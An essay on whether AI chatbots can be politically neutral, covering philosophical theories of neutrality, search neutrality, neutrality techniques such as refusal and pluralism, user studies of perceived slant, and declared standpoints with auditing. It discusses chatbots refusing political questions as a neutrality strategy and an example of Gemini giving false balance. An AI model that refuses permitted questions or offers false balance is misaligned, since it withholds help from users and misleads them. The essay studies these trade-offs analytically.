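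Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory of justice. According to Dai and Xiao, he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably make the social climate favor some views over others, and trying to counteract this is futile. For example, if a school teaches every child about several religions, the strictest ones will probably lose some members, even if no teacher wants that.

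Neutrality of aim can be too easy to achieve. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines legislators who establish a church because its popularity will strengthen the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether its teachings are true, so their aim is neutral, yet many people would say the policy isn't. Patten proposes neutrality of treatment instead, which means giving rival views equivalent amounts of help or hindrance. He regards it as a strong reason for or against a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

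The idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" is from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) quotes this remark to support approximating neutrality in chatbots. But Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), reads the same book as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality.

One of Raz's examples helps explain how both readings are possible. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have sold something useful that only one of them lacked. Most people would say that Uruguay would have stopped being neutral if it had started selling this during the war. But if withholding help counts as hindering, not selling it also hindered the side that lacked it. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help and hindrance,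 and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to the others.

Neutrality can be a matter of degree, but people can say which of two policies is closer to neutral only after they have chosen a baseline. Height is also a matter of degree, and surveyors can rank mountains once they agree where to measure from. Everest is the highest above sea level, but the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is further from the centre of the Earth.

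Even an agreed scale may have no neutral point. Iwasa imagines two people who want −4 and 6 units of some good. The state can be neutral by providing 1 unit, which is 5 away from what each of them wants. If a third person wants exactly 1 unit, providing it favours that person, and no other amount is equally far from what all three want. Providing 1,000 units would treat them almost equally, since the distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, but nobody wants 1,000. A chatbot could be neutral in a similar way by giving an irrelevant answer to every political question, but nobody would want that answer.

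Iwasa also objects that a neutral state isn't neutral between neutral politics and, say, theocracy. Patten can accept this because he bases neutrality on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, and he doesn't claim that this value is itself neutral. Similarly, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. *Neutrality, Political* adds that the values behind neutrality must determine whether it requires neutral reasons or equal impact.

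### Why a search engine can't be neutral

In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the seventies. Its founders began campaigning for "search neutrality", meaning that search engines should rank pages by relevance alone. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) argues that no search engine can do this.

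He calls a system neutral only if values external to its aim don't affect its results. If the law requires an agency to distribute vaccines to save the most lives, the agency isn't neutral when it withholds them from provinces because a rival party governs them. For a search engine that aims at relevance, every other value is external.

Someone who searches for "hurricane" might find two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and a little-known storm called Hortense. The other explains briefly how hurricanes form, and also covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes. The second covers a more popular topic, and tornadoes are more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are. Informativeness, popularity and similarity are all dimensions of relevance, and Phillips-Brown argues that no weighting of them is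 the correct one.

Suppose the first page scores 9 for informativeness and 3 for popularity, and the second scores 5 and 8. If informativeness has weight *w* and popularity has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 3 + 6*w* and 8 − 3*w*. The first page ranks higher if *w* is more than 5/9, and the second ranks higher if it is less. The search engine has to put one page above the other, but the aim of relevance doesn't determine *w*, so choosing *w* requires some other value judgment.

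One objection Phillips-Brown considers is that the searcher's purpose might supply the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that he did it because that's where the money is. A robber and a priest who type in the same question want different pages, and a search engine could take account of that. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that favours one weighting over another.

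The search engine might also choose among the weightings at random. Phillips-Brown compares this to a newspaper that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the six, there is a two-in-three chance that it interviews a Republican. If it first draws lots between the parties, each party has an equal chance, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. Someone has to decide whether the draw should be neutral between parties or between candidates.

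Phillips-Brown assumes without much argument that having several dimensions sometimes makes things impossible to compare, which some philosophers deny. But even if there is a correct way to weight the dimensions, engineers can't use it until they know what it is.

Phillips-Brown argues that complaints of bias can still have a point even if every search engine is biased in this sense, because external values can play two roles. They *override* relevance when they push a less relevant page above a more relevant one. In 2017 the European Union found that Google had done this by favouring its own shopping service, and fined it €2.42 billion. External values *complement* relevance when they only settle the weights that relevance leaves open. A search engine can avoid overriding relevance but not complementing it, so critics should ask which values complement it.

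An auditor can detect some overriding without knowing the right weights. Suppose a third page scores 4 for informativeness and 2 for popularity, and the other two pages score higher on both. No weighting could put the third page first. If it comes first anyway, and the search engine's owner also owns the page, the complaint is strong.

A search engine that never overrides its aim can also have a bad aim. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a Holocaust denial page from a neo-Nazi site. Phillips-Brown points out that a denial is relevant to the question, so this was the correct result for a search engine that aimed only at relevance. Under that aim, demoting the page because it was false would have counted as bias. He proposes adding truth to the aim, which makes the same demotion neutral.

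### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that chatbots can't be neutral either, because moderate views are also a political position, silence tends to favour the stronger side, and models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's biases. They add that a model that is neutral on average may still slant a particular answer. This point is weaker because a developer could allow for such slants with a stated margin.

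They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system, and one to all the AI systems in use. In the definitions below, *M*(*x*) is the model's response to question *x*, *y*\* is the answer the user would prefer, and *k* is a threshold that someone has to choose. The letters *b* and *B* stand for descriptions of bias, and *K* and *L* stand for sets of facts about users, such as where they live.

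| Technique | What happens | Definition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model doesn't answer | *M*(*x*) = ∅ | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It says something related instead | dist(*M*(*x*), *y*\*) > *k* | Users may be confused, or see a hint of an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives all reasonable views | *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ} | Long answers, and possible false balance |
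| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer with a label | *M*(*x*) = {*y*ᵢ, *b*(*i*)} | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers all users alike | *M*(*x*, *K*) ≈ *M*(*x*, *L*) | No personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's leaning | User *U*ⱼ gets model *M*ⱼ | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's bias | *M*ᵢ with *B*(*i*) | The bias remains |
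| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases compete | Var(*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)) > *k* | Contradictory answers and unsafe models |

Fisher and colleagues use the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A model that refuses to answer is unlikely to mislead anyone about its opinion, but it doesn't help the user. If it refuses this question but answers a similar one about police budgets, its refusals may favour one side.

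A model that avoids the question might say that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. It would be more useful to say that the current share is 30 percent, but some users would take that as an endorsement of the figure.

Under reasonable pluralism, the model's answer could explain that some people want a larger share because schooling raises later earnings, others prefer lower taxes or more spending on health, and others care more about how schools use the money. It would still have to either include or omit people who want to abolish public schools.

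With output transparency, the model might recommend 35 percent and note that this puts public services ahead of low taxes. Users can see from the note which way the answer leans, but not how much to adjust for it. In an experiment described in GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, people set budgets after talking to chatbots with partisan instructions. Republicans gave more to education after talking to liberal versions, and Democrats gave more to public safety after talking to conservative ones. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can still sway people who know about the bias.

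Techniques for making a whole system more neutral can conflict. Suppose one user wants to spend more on schools and another wants to spend less. Uniform neutrality requires the model to give them the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires it to give them different ones. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the midterms, memory moved answers slightly towards each user's own party. This made ChatGPT slightly less neutral by the uniform standard but slightly more neutral by the reflective one, so whether a change makes a model more neutral depends on which standard is used.

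The definitions are also easier to satisfy than their names suggest. A model that recommended the same party to everyone would count as uniformly neutral. Fisher and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that such a model's individual answers may still be biased. An answer about volcanoes would count as avoiding the school question, because the definition sets a minimum distance from the preferred answer but no maximum. Three models at −10, −6 and −2 on a left-right scale have the same variance as three at −4, 0 and 4, although the first three are all on the left.

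One possible target is that a model's answers to Democrats and Republicans differ no more than its answers to one person who asks twice. This target is well defined by this reference's working test once someone chooses a measure of difference. But it should be only one of several targets, because a thoroughly partisan model could meet it by giving both groups the same partisan answers.

For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", with separate entries for economic and social leanings and a different label for each country. Diversity among models depends on this kind of disclosure, since users can't balance one slant against another without knowing what the slants are. A Manhattan Institute report warns that models with different leanings could also increase polarization.

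A developer with all these techniques still needs a rule for choosing among them. Fisher and colleagues discuss a fixed decision tree, which anyone can inspect but which works poorly for questions such as whether people are causing climate change. They also discuss letting users vote on the kind of response they prefer, which adapts better but may favour the majority.

The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3 percent of questions about political opinions, which was the desired response. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8 percent of questions about universal rights, where the desired response was a direct answer. These rights came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to medical care. American politicians disagree about whether the state should guarantee that right, so several views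 may have been reasonable on at least one of the questions where Claude's answer was counted as wrong. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75 percent agreement with its labels.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Reasonable pluralism is close to an idea from pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems for people whose values differ. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model can answer from whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

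Suppose half of a population wants to keep the schools' share of the budget as it is, 35 percent want to raise it and 15 percent want to cut it. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain all three positions to everyone. A steerable model could help a teacher prepare for a debate by arguing for a cut. If 100 people each asked a distributional model for one answer, it would tell about 15 of them that the share should be cut.

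The distributional model is useful for simulating a survey, but most people who ask it a question once will hear only one side. The Overton-pluralistic model avoids this, but a view that 1 percent of people hold may take up a third of its answer. Steering resembles reflective neutrality, except that users can also steer a model towards views they reject. None of the eight techniques closely matches the distributional kind. A developer who promises "pluralism" therefore has to specify which kind and, if it is distributional, which population the model should represent.

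### What users judge to be neutral

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University let users judge neutrality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

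*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant. Users perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The researchers then prompted the models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, an earlier answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba had supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus. Users judged the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

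Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a newer round of ratings, from late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This is encouraging for developers, because some earlier studies found that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. But if people who dislike an answer tend to call it both slanted and poor, the two ratings will be correlated even if neutrality doesn't improve quality.

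Users may also have been responding to tone. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". To separate tone from content, researchers could add these words to one-sided answers and see whether the ratings improve.

A reputation for neutrality matters even when a model is right about the facts. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed one of their mistaken economic beliefs with ChatGPT. A warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. So a developer who wants a chatbot to correct false beliefs has a reason to make it seem fair to both parties. But this can tempt the developer to soften facts that one party dislikes. Hall suspects that users may perceive even plainly stated facts as biased.

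### Settled facts, excluded views and the status quo

The most common objection to giving several views is that it creates false balance by treating a badly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed this. Hall answers the false balance objection by confining neutrality to questions on which the evidence is mixed or people's values differ.

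On the school budget, a model would then need to give several views only on how much schools should get at the expense of hospitals or taxpayers. As with OpenAI's rule, someone still has to decide which questions call for several views. Hall concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult, and asks developers to publish how they do it.

Requiring balance can also lead to silence. Under the Fairness Doctrine (1949 to 1987), US broadcasters had to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them. Many people believe that stations responded by avoiding controversy. A chatbot developer who expects a penalty for every unbalanced answer has a similar reason to make the model refuse controversial questions.

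Deciding which views count as reasonable is harder, and Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the rerun of the Washington Post's test, used popularity within each party to decide which questions were open. Popularity is easy to measure, but this rule would have excluded women's suffrage for much of the nineteenth century.

In Patten's theory, the state owes no neutrality to views that would deny other people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, because that opportunity is the reason for being neutral. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a view would be claiming a protection that the view would deny to others. Applied to a chatbot, the theory gives a principled reason not to present religious persecution as one option among several. It doesn't help much with the school budget, because nearly every position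 on it is compatible with that opportunity.

Neutrality may also favour whatever already exists. Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore about a father whose two children are quarrelling. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. A chatbot that mentions only the schools' current share of the budget may likewise help those who want to keep that share unchanged.

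Reasonable pluralism is a partial answer, because it also presents the case for change. But if most users already know the arguments for the current budget and few know those for changing it, a balanced answer will probably move more people towards change. Its effects are then unequal in the other direction, as Rawls would have expected.

Raz concluded from the case of the two children that neutrality and fairness are different. The father who stays out of the quarrel may be neutral, but he is unfair to the weaker child. If a developer thinks that a group has had too little say in a debate, it can give that group's arguments more space, but it should defend this choice as fair rather than describe the answer as neutral.

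## Declared standpoints instead of neutrality

A developer who gives a neglected group's arguments more space, and calls the result fair rather than neutral, has openly taken a standpoint. Some philosophers think everyone who makes claims about the world should declare their standpoint, because nobody can describe the world without one. A chatbot developer could do this by publishing a declared standpoint, a statement of the values and assumptions behind the system's answers.

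The proposal comes mainly from feminist philosophy of science. By the 1980s, feminist biologists and social scientists had found many sexist assumptions in research that had passed the usual checks. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, asks how researchers with open political aims could have corrected the work of people trying to be neutral.

### Seeing from somewhere

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) objected to "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a National Geographic anniversary volume with colour pictures of the outer planets and of immune cells facing viruses. Technicians had assembled the planet pictures from digital signals and the cell pictures from radiation that human eyes can't detect, but readers seemed to be looking straight at the planets and cells.

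Haraway thought people should learn how each device produces its pictures, much as it helps to know that a dog sees few colours but smells a great deal. She did not conclude that the pictures were false. She called a claim irresponsible if nobody can be called to account for it, and it is hard to hold anyone to account for a claim that seems to come from no particular standpoint.

Haraway criticized relativism just as strongly, calling it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Some of her colleagues argued that scientific claims were only attempts to gain power. Haraway thought this left feminists unable to say anything about the world with confidence, including that women were badly treated. She wanted to admit that every claim has a history and still give faithful accounts of a real world.

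Her objection to relativism also applies to a chatbot that lists every view on the school budget and gives each equal space. Someone chose which views to list and how to word them, but the answer reads as if nobody had.

Harding argues that value-neutrality is too weak a standard. Scientists can find and remove values they disagree about, because someone will object. Values they all share go unnoticed, however carefully they follow their methods. The same could happen with people who rate chatbot answers. If half the raters favour higher taxes and half oppose them, some will object to a slanted answer about taxes. If all of them assume that economic growth is good, they will rate an answer that assumes the same as fully objective.

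Her remedy, "strong objectivity", has two parts. Researchers should take their questions from the lives of people with little power, and they should examine themselves and their own community as critically as they examine their subject. She borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the caring for children, the old and the sick, which frees some men to spend their days on abstract problems. To those men, the care can look like part of nature rather than work. A sociologist who starts from the carers' daily lives will ask why the care falls to them and how it affects the economy, and will learn something about the men's lives too.

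Harding considers the starting point necessary for the most objective research but not sufficient. She doesn't think that women are always right about such things, or that only women can ask the questions. She also claims that values which advance democracy have distorted research less than other values have. Anyone who doubts this historical claim could check it against the cases.

### Objectivity as a property of a community

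Helen Longino, who drew up the rival list of scientific virtues, applies the word "objective" to communities. An individual scientist may be thoroughly partisan, because colleagues with other values will notice the assumptions that the scientist takes for granted. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, sets out Longino's four conditions, which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- It has publicly recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
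- Its members change their views in response to criticism.
- They share some standards, including fit with the evidence, to which critics can appeal.
- They have equal intellectual authority whatever their race, sex or nationality, "tempered" only by differences in expertise.

OpenAI's process for revising its Model Spec partly meets these conditions. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI publishes the text, collects comments on it, and has made many changes in response. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Outsiders can therefore criticise the text with some hope of a response, but they have far less authority than staff. If staff share an assumption that users don't, staff still decide whether users' objections to it are sound.

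Rolin reports two worries about Longino's account. One is that it gives little help to a scientist stuck in a community that ignores criticism. The other is that a racist minority among scientists could demand a hearing for the sake of greater objectivity. Longino's condition about shared standards seems to answer part of the second worry, since a community can stop listening to claims that have repeatedly failed to fit the evidence, but it doesn't help when a minority's claims are about values.

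Scheman (2013) adds that beliefs should be worthy of other people's trust as well as likely to be true. People sometimes have good reason to distrust a well-founded belief, as the villagers did when the boy who had cried wolf finally saw a wolf. If a company has hidden one slant in its chatbot, users may reject the chatbot's accurate answers too.

### Stepping back without arriving

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel is the best-known defender of detachment, but he didn't think anyone could reach a view from nowhere, even though the title of his 1986 book, *The View from Nowhere*, sounds like the god trick. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes objectivity as a method that people can apply repeatedly. They step back from their present view and form a new one that has to explain the old view and its relation to the world.

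He traces three steps in physics. People first realise that their perceptions come from the effects of things on their bodies. They then see that the same things affect one another when nobody is looking, so a thing's real nature need not resemble its appearance. Finally, they try to describe that nature without using any human sense. For example, a thermometer gives one reading for the lukewarm water that feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, and a physicist can describe the water as moving molecules, in terms that a creature without a sense of warmth could understand.

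The physicist's description explains why the two hands disagree, but it leaves out what the warmth feels like. Nagel thinks people can go some way towards an objective account of experience by thinking of their own point of view as one among many. He argues that the account will always be incomplete, and that forcing it to be complete produces a "false objectification". According to *A Passion for the Beyond* in the London Review of Books, Nagel holds that an objective account describes a point of view without being given from it.

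Nagel and Haraway agree that everyone sees from some standpoint, but they differ about what makes one view better than another. Nagel prefers views that depend less on the peculiarities of the viewer, while Haraway prefers views that are open to challenge and connected to views from elsewhere. Nagel's account suits a developer who wants each version of a chatbot to depend less on the habits of a particular group of raters. The developer can make progress toward that goal without ever fully reaching it.

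A model that steps back from a question about inheritance tax might replace "the tax is unfair" with "people who see wealth as family property tend to find the tax unfair, while people who care most about equal chances tend to find it fair". More people could accept the second statement, whatever they think of the tax. But it leaves open whether the user should support the tax, and someone still had to pick those two values out of many.

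### The bias paradox

Critics of biased research say that men's partial view distorted science, but they also say that an impartial view is impossible. In that case, partiality can't be what was wrong, and the critics seem to lose their reason for complaint. The American philosopher Louise Antony named this the bias paradox in 1993 and returned to it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022). *The bias paradox* argues that the paradox is a problem for anyone who rejects absolute objectivity. That includes an AI company that says every chatbot has a standpoint and then wants to correct a slant in its own.

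Antony answers that good biases are the ones that lead to truth. She starts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that learning requires inductive bias. A child without inborn tendencies to favour some grammars over others, for example, would never learn to speak.

Whether a tendency leads to truth depends on the circumstances. Children told that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect the same of others than children told that she "eats carrots whenever she can". A noun seems to suggest a kind of person with a fixed nature. This habit of generalising helps people learn that ducks lay eggs, but it is harmful when a few members of an unfamiliar religion commit a violent crime and people conclude that the whole group is violent.

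In an unjust society, a true statement can mislead, and fact-checking a chatbot's answers would not catch this. Suppose someone asks why elite universities have so few women scientists and is told that most women value family over career. Antony thinks this claim is probably true, but as an explanation it suggests that women are like this by nature, and it hides the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two.

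Antony keeps objectivity as an ideal but applies it to inquirers' desires instead of their beliefs. In her view, an inquiry is objective to the extent that the people conducting it don't mind how it turns out. This is why a tobacco company shouldn't fund research on smoking. In Ohio in 2004, the official in charge of election policy was also honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state, which compromised his position whether or not he did anything wrong. Since few people are wholly disinterested, Antony wants inquirers to have varied interests, so that no single one controls the result. Longino wants them to have similarly varied beliefs.

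Standpoint theorists such as Harding argue instead that some positions are better than others for particular questions. A live-in maid has to understand her employers' world to keep her job, while they can get by knowing little about hers. Rolin stresses that people have to develop this advantage together, and that it covers only some aspects of society.

Longino objected that this is circular, because judging which standpoint gives the best view already requires a standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* reports that standpoint theorists have since replaced general claims of superiority with narrower ones that can be tested against evidence.

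Rolin describes a case that shows how such a test might work. According to the hygiene hypothesis, cleaner surroundings have led to more allergies and asthma. The philosopher Sharyn Clough argued that researchers studying it should look at feminist work on how parents raise girls and boys. If parents keep girls cleaner, the hypothesis predicts a difference between girls' and boys' allergies. Clough came to the question through feminist values, but whether the prediction is true doesn't depend on them.

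*Bias paradox* resolves the apparent contradiction by separating two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits what a person already believes, and objectively justified if such fit also tends to lead to truth. Everyone's beliefs can then depend on their situation, even though some situations lead to truth more reliably than others. This shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't identify whose situation is better.

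Antony and the standpoint theorists both rely on checking views against the world, which works for questions about allergies or whether the climate is changing. There is no such check for how heavily to tax inheritances. Some feminist philosophers reply that moral judgments are also true or false, and that the evidence supports theirs, but an AI company can hardly expect all its users to agree. The argument for declaring a standpoint is therefore strongest on questions of value, where the company can't show that its standpoint is correct.

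### What a company could declare

A declaration for a chatbot could have several parts, and each leaves something out.

- **A specification or constitution** states the values that the developer intends. OpenAI notes that its Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and custom instructions.
- **The system prompt** can change answers a great deal, as the rerun of the Washington Post's test showed. A company can rewrite a prompt overnight, so a published copy needs a date.
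- **Records of the training data and the graders** would show what text the model learned from, who rated its answers, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. By Harding's argument, the record should also describe what the graders had in common.
- **A label in the answer itself** reaches users who will never read a specification. But if the model writes the label, whatever slants the answer may slant the label as well.

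On Antony's account, a company should also declare its interests. A chatbot's maker has a stake in how the chatbot answers questions about AI regulation or a rival's products. OpenAI has made some promises about such interests, saying it will not optimise answers for revenue, or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user. It also lists "license to operate" among its three goals for deploying models, alongside empowering people and preventing serious harm. A reader can take that as a warning that OpenAI has a reason to avoid answers that would anger governments.

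### Two ways of stating values

OpenAI openly says that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden". It argues that a more intelligent model would still need the Spec, since intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. It defends the Spec mainly on the grounds that a public text lets people tell whether an odd answer is a fault or was intended, and argue about a rule before the company changes it.

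OpenAI gives a more substantial reason for having models follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result. If it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. This reason rests on the value OpenAI places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it is not neutral, though it may sound that way. Someone who thinks a chatbot should refuse to help start a tobacco company ranks those values lower than OpenAI does.

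Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec widened the gap. The two kinds of document suit different purposes. A patient who knows a clinic's rules can predict a routine appointment better than one who knows only that the doctor is kind. In an emergency that the rules don't cover, the doctor's character is the better guide. Rules are also easier to test, because an auditor can look for cases where the model broke one.

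When OpenAI retired its style guidance in October, it removed whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about what counts as a value, and outsiders can join the argument because both versions are public.

Neither company has chosen a declared standpoint instead of neutrality. Anthropic used a system prompt that tells Claude to be even-handed, and OpenAI keeps objectivity as a default. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This promise is no clearer than the word "objectivity", so an auditor checking whether OpenAI has kept it would have to know what the company means by that word and what it intended.

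### When the label is wrong

Openly partisan chatbots are a simpler kind of declared standpoint. Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, "with Christian values and conservative principles". Yet The Decoder reports that in the Washington Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A conservative who chose Arya for its label would often have unexpectedly been given left-leaning arguments.

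The result doesn't quite show that Gab's statement is false. The Post's short answers and fringe questions pushed several models to the left, and a Christian may oppose the death penalty on religious grounds. "Conservative" covers both people who want free trade and those who want high tariffs, so it doesn't determine an answer about tariffs. By this reference's working test, "Arya is conservative" is as poorly defined as "Arya is neutral".

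Companies that promise neutrality can be wrong about their products too. xAI promotes Grok as unbiased, but Harrison reports that when Americans rated models for slant, both Republicans and Democrats rated xAI's the second most left-leaning. In the Post's later test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as its competitors, or on their output. It also infers that somebody probably adjusted the model on trans rights, because Grok gave only the right-leaning side there, matching the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. This is weak evidence, since Grok gave only the right-leaning side in about a third of its answers, and one of them could easily match Musk's view by chance. A dated record of changes to Grok's training and prompts would be much better evidence.

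### Choosing a chatbot that agrees

Even accurate labels could lead people to choose an AI that agrees with them. Andrew Hall, who helped run the survey of slant, told Harrison that it seems a good idea for companies to offer models with different political views. No company would then appear to dictate values to everyone, and users would feel less coerced. But he also asked whether it is good for people to have an AI that "only tells you things you already believe".

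Suppose 1,000 people on the left and 1,000 on the right choose between a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot, and 80 percent of each group choose the one that agrees with them. Each chatbot then has 1,000 users, so the market as a whole looks balanced, but 1,600 of the 2,000 people hear mostly their own side. If everyone used a single chatbot that gave both sides, they would all hear some opposing arguments.

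Haraway would not have recommended such a market. She thought people see better by learning to look from positions other than their own, and warned that identity alone is "a bad visual system". Declared standpoints can help them do this if they consult a chatbot they expect to disagree with, as some people read two newspapers. Companies could make this easier by showing a second answer from another declared standpoint next to the first.

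Hall also advises each company to decide which values it won't compromise on and which it is willing to be neutral about. This seems the most practical arrangement. A company could declare that it opposes religious persecution and still give several views on the school budget.

### What a warning does to persuasion

People who know about a chatbot's slant may not fully allow for it, so disclosure may give only limited protection to those who keep using it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect on people warned that it was biased against their party.

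The reduction wasn't clearly a benefit. ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs, so the people who discounted it ended up further from the truth. The warning also told participants that the chatbot was against them, which may provoke more resistance than a company's calm statement of its own values.

To learn whether disclosure helps, researchers would have to vary both the disclosure and the answer. Some participants would get a slanted answer and others a balanced one, and half of each group would first read an accurate description of the answer. A good disclosure would reduce the influence of the slanted answer but barely change that of the balanced one. If it reduced both equally, it would only have made people more suspicious. The researchers could then repeat the test with false descriptions. If labelling a chatbot "balanced" made its slanted answers more persuasive, using unchecked labels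 would be worse than using no labels.

### Making a declaration checkable

OpenAI tests how well its models follow its own declaration, the Model Spec, using Model Spec Evals, which cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. In these tests, newer models follow the Spec better than older ones. OpenAI says this is partly because it measured older models against rules written after their release, though it thinks the effect is small.

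When a model departs from the Spec, users can't easily tell why. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its models, so the training may not have caught up. Training may also have taught the wrong behaviour by accident, missed the case, or produced the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new questions. OpenAI could remove some of this doubt by marking the rules it believes the current model already follows.

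Outsiders could test a declaration more easily if it predicted particular answers. "The model values public services" predicts very little. A company could say that when a user asks for one recommendation about a city budget and states no preference, the model will put public services ahead of tax cuts in about 80 percent of its answers. This declaration meets the working test once the company has named the kinds of budget question it covers and graders can agree on what counts as putting services first. If the declaration is accurate and auditors ask 200 such questions, the result will usually fall between about 74 and 86 percent. A result of 60 percent would show that the declaration was wrong.

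The auditors should write the questions themselves, so that the company can't train the model on them. They should also test the product people use, with its system prompt and memory, because OpenAI has objected to a test that used its developer interface. Officials who buy chatbots for the US government could ask for such evidence before they accept a document as disclosure.

A declaration can be accurate but useless if every chatbot would meet it, which is probably true of "our model values honesty". Auditors could check for this by giving readers four companies' declarations and an unlabelled batch of answers from each company's model, then asking them to match each batch to a declaration. Readers who guessed would get one in four right on average. If readers who had studied the declarations did no better, the declarations would not have helped them tell the models apart.
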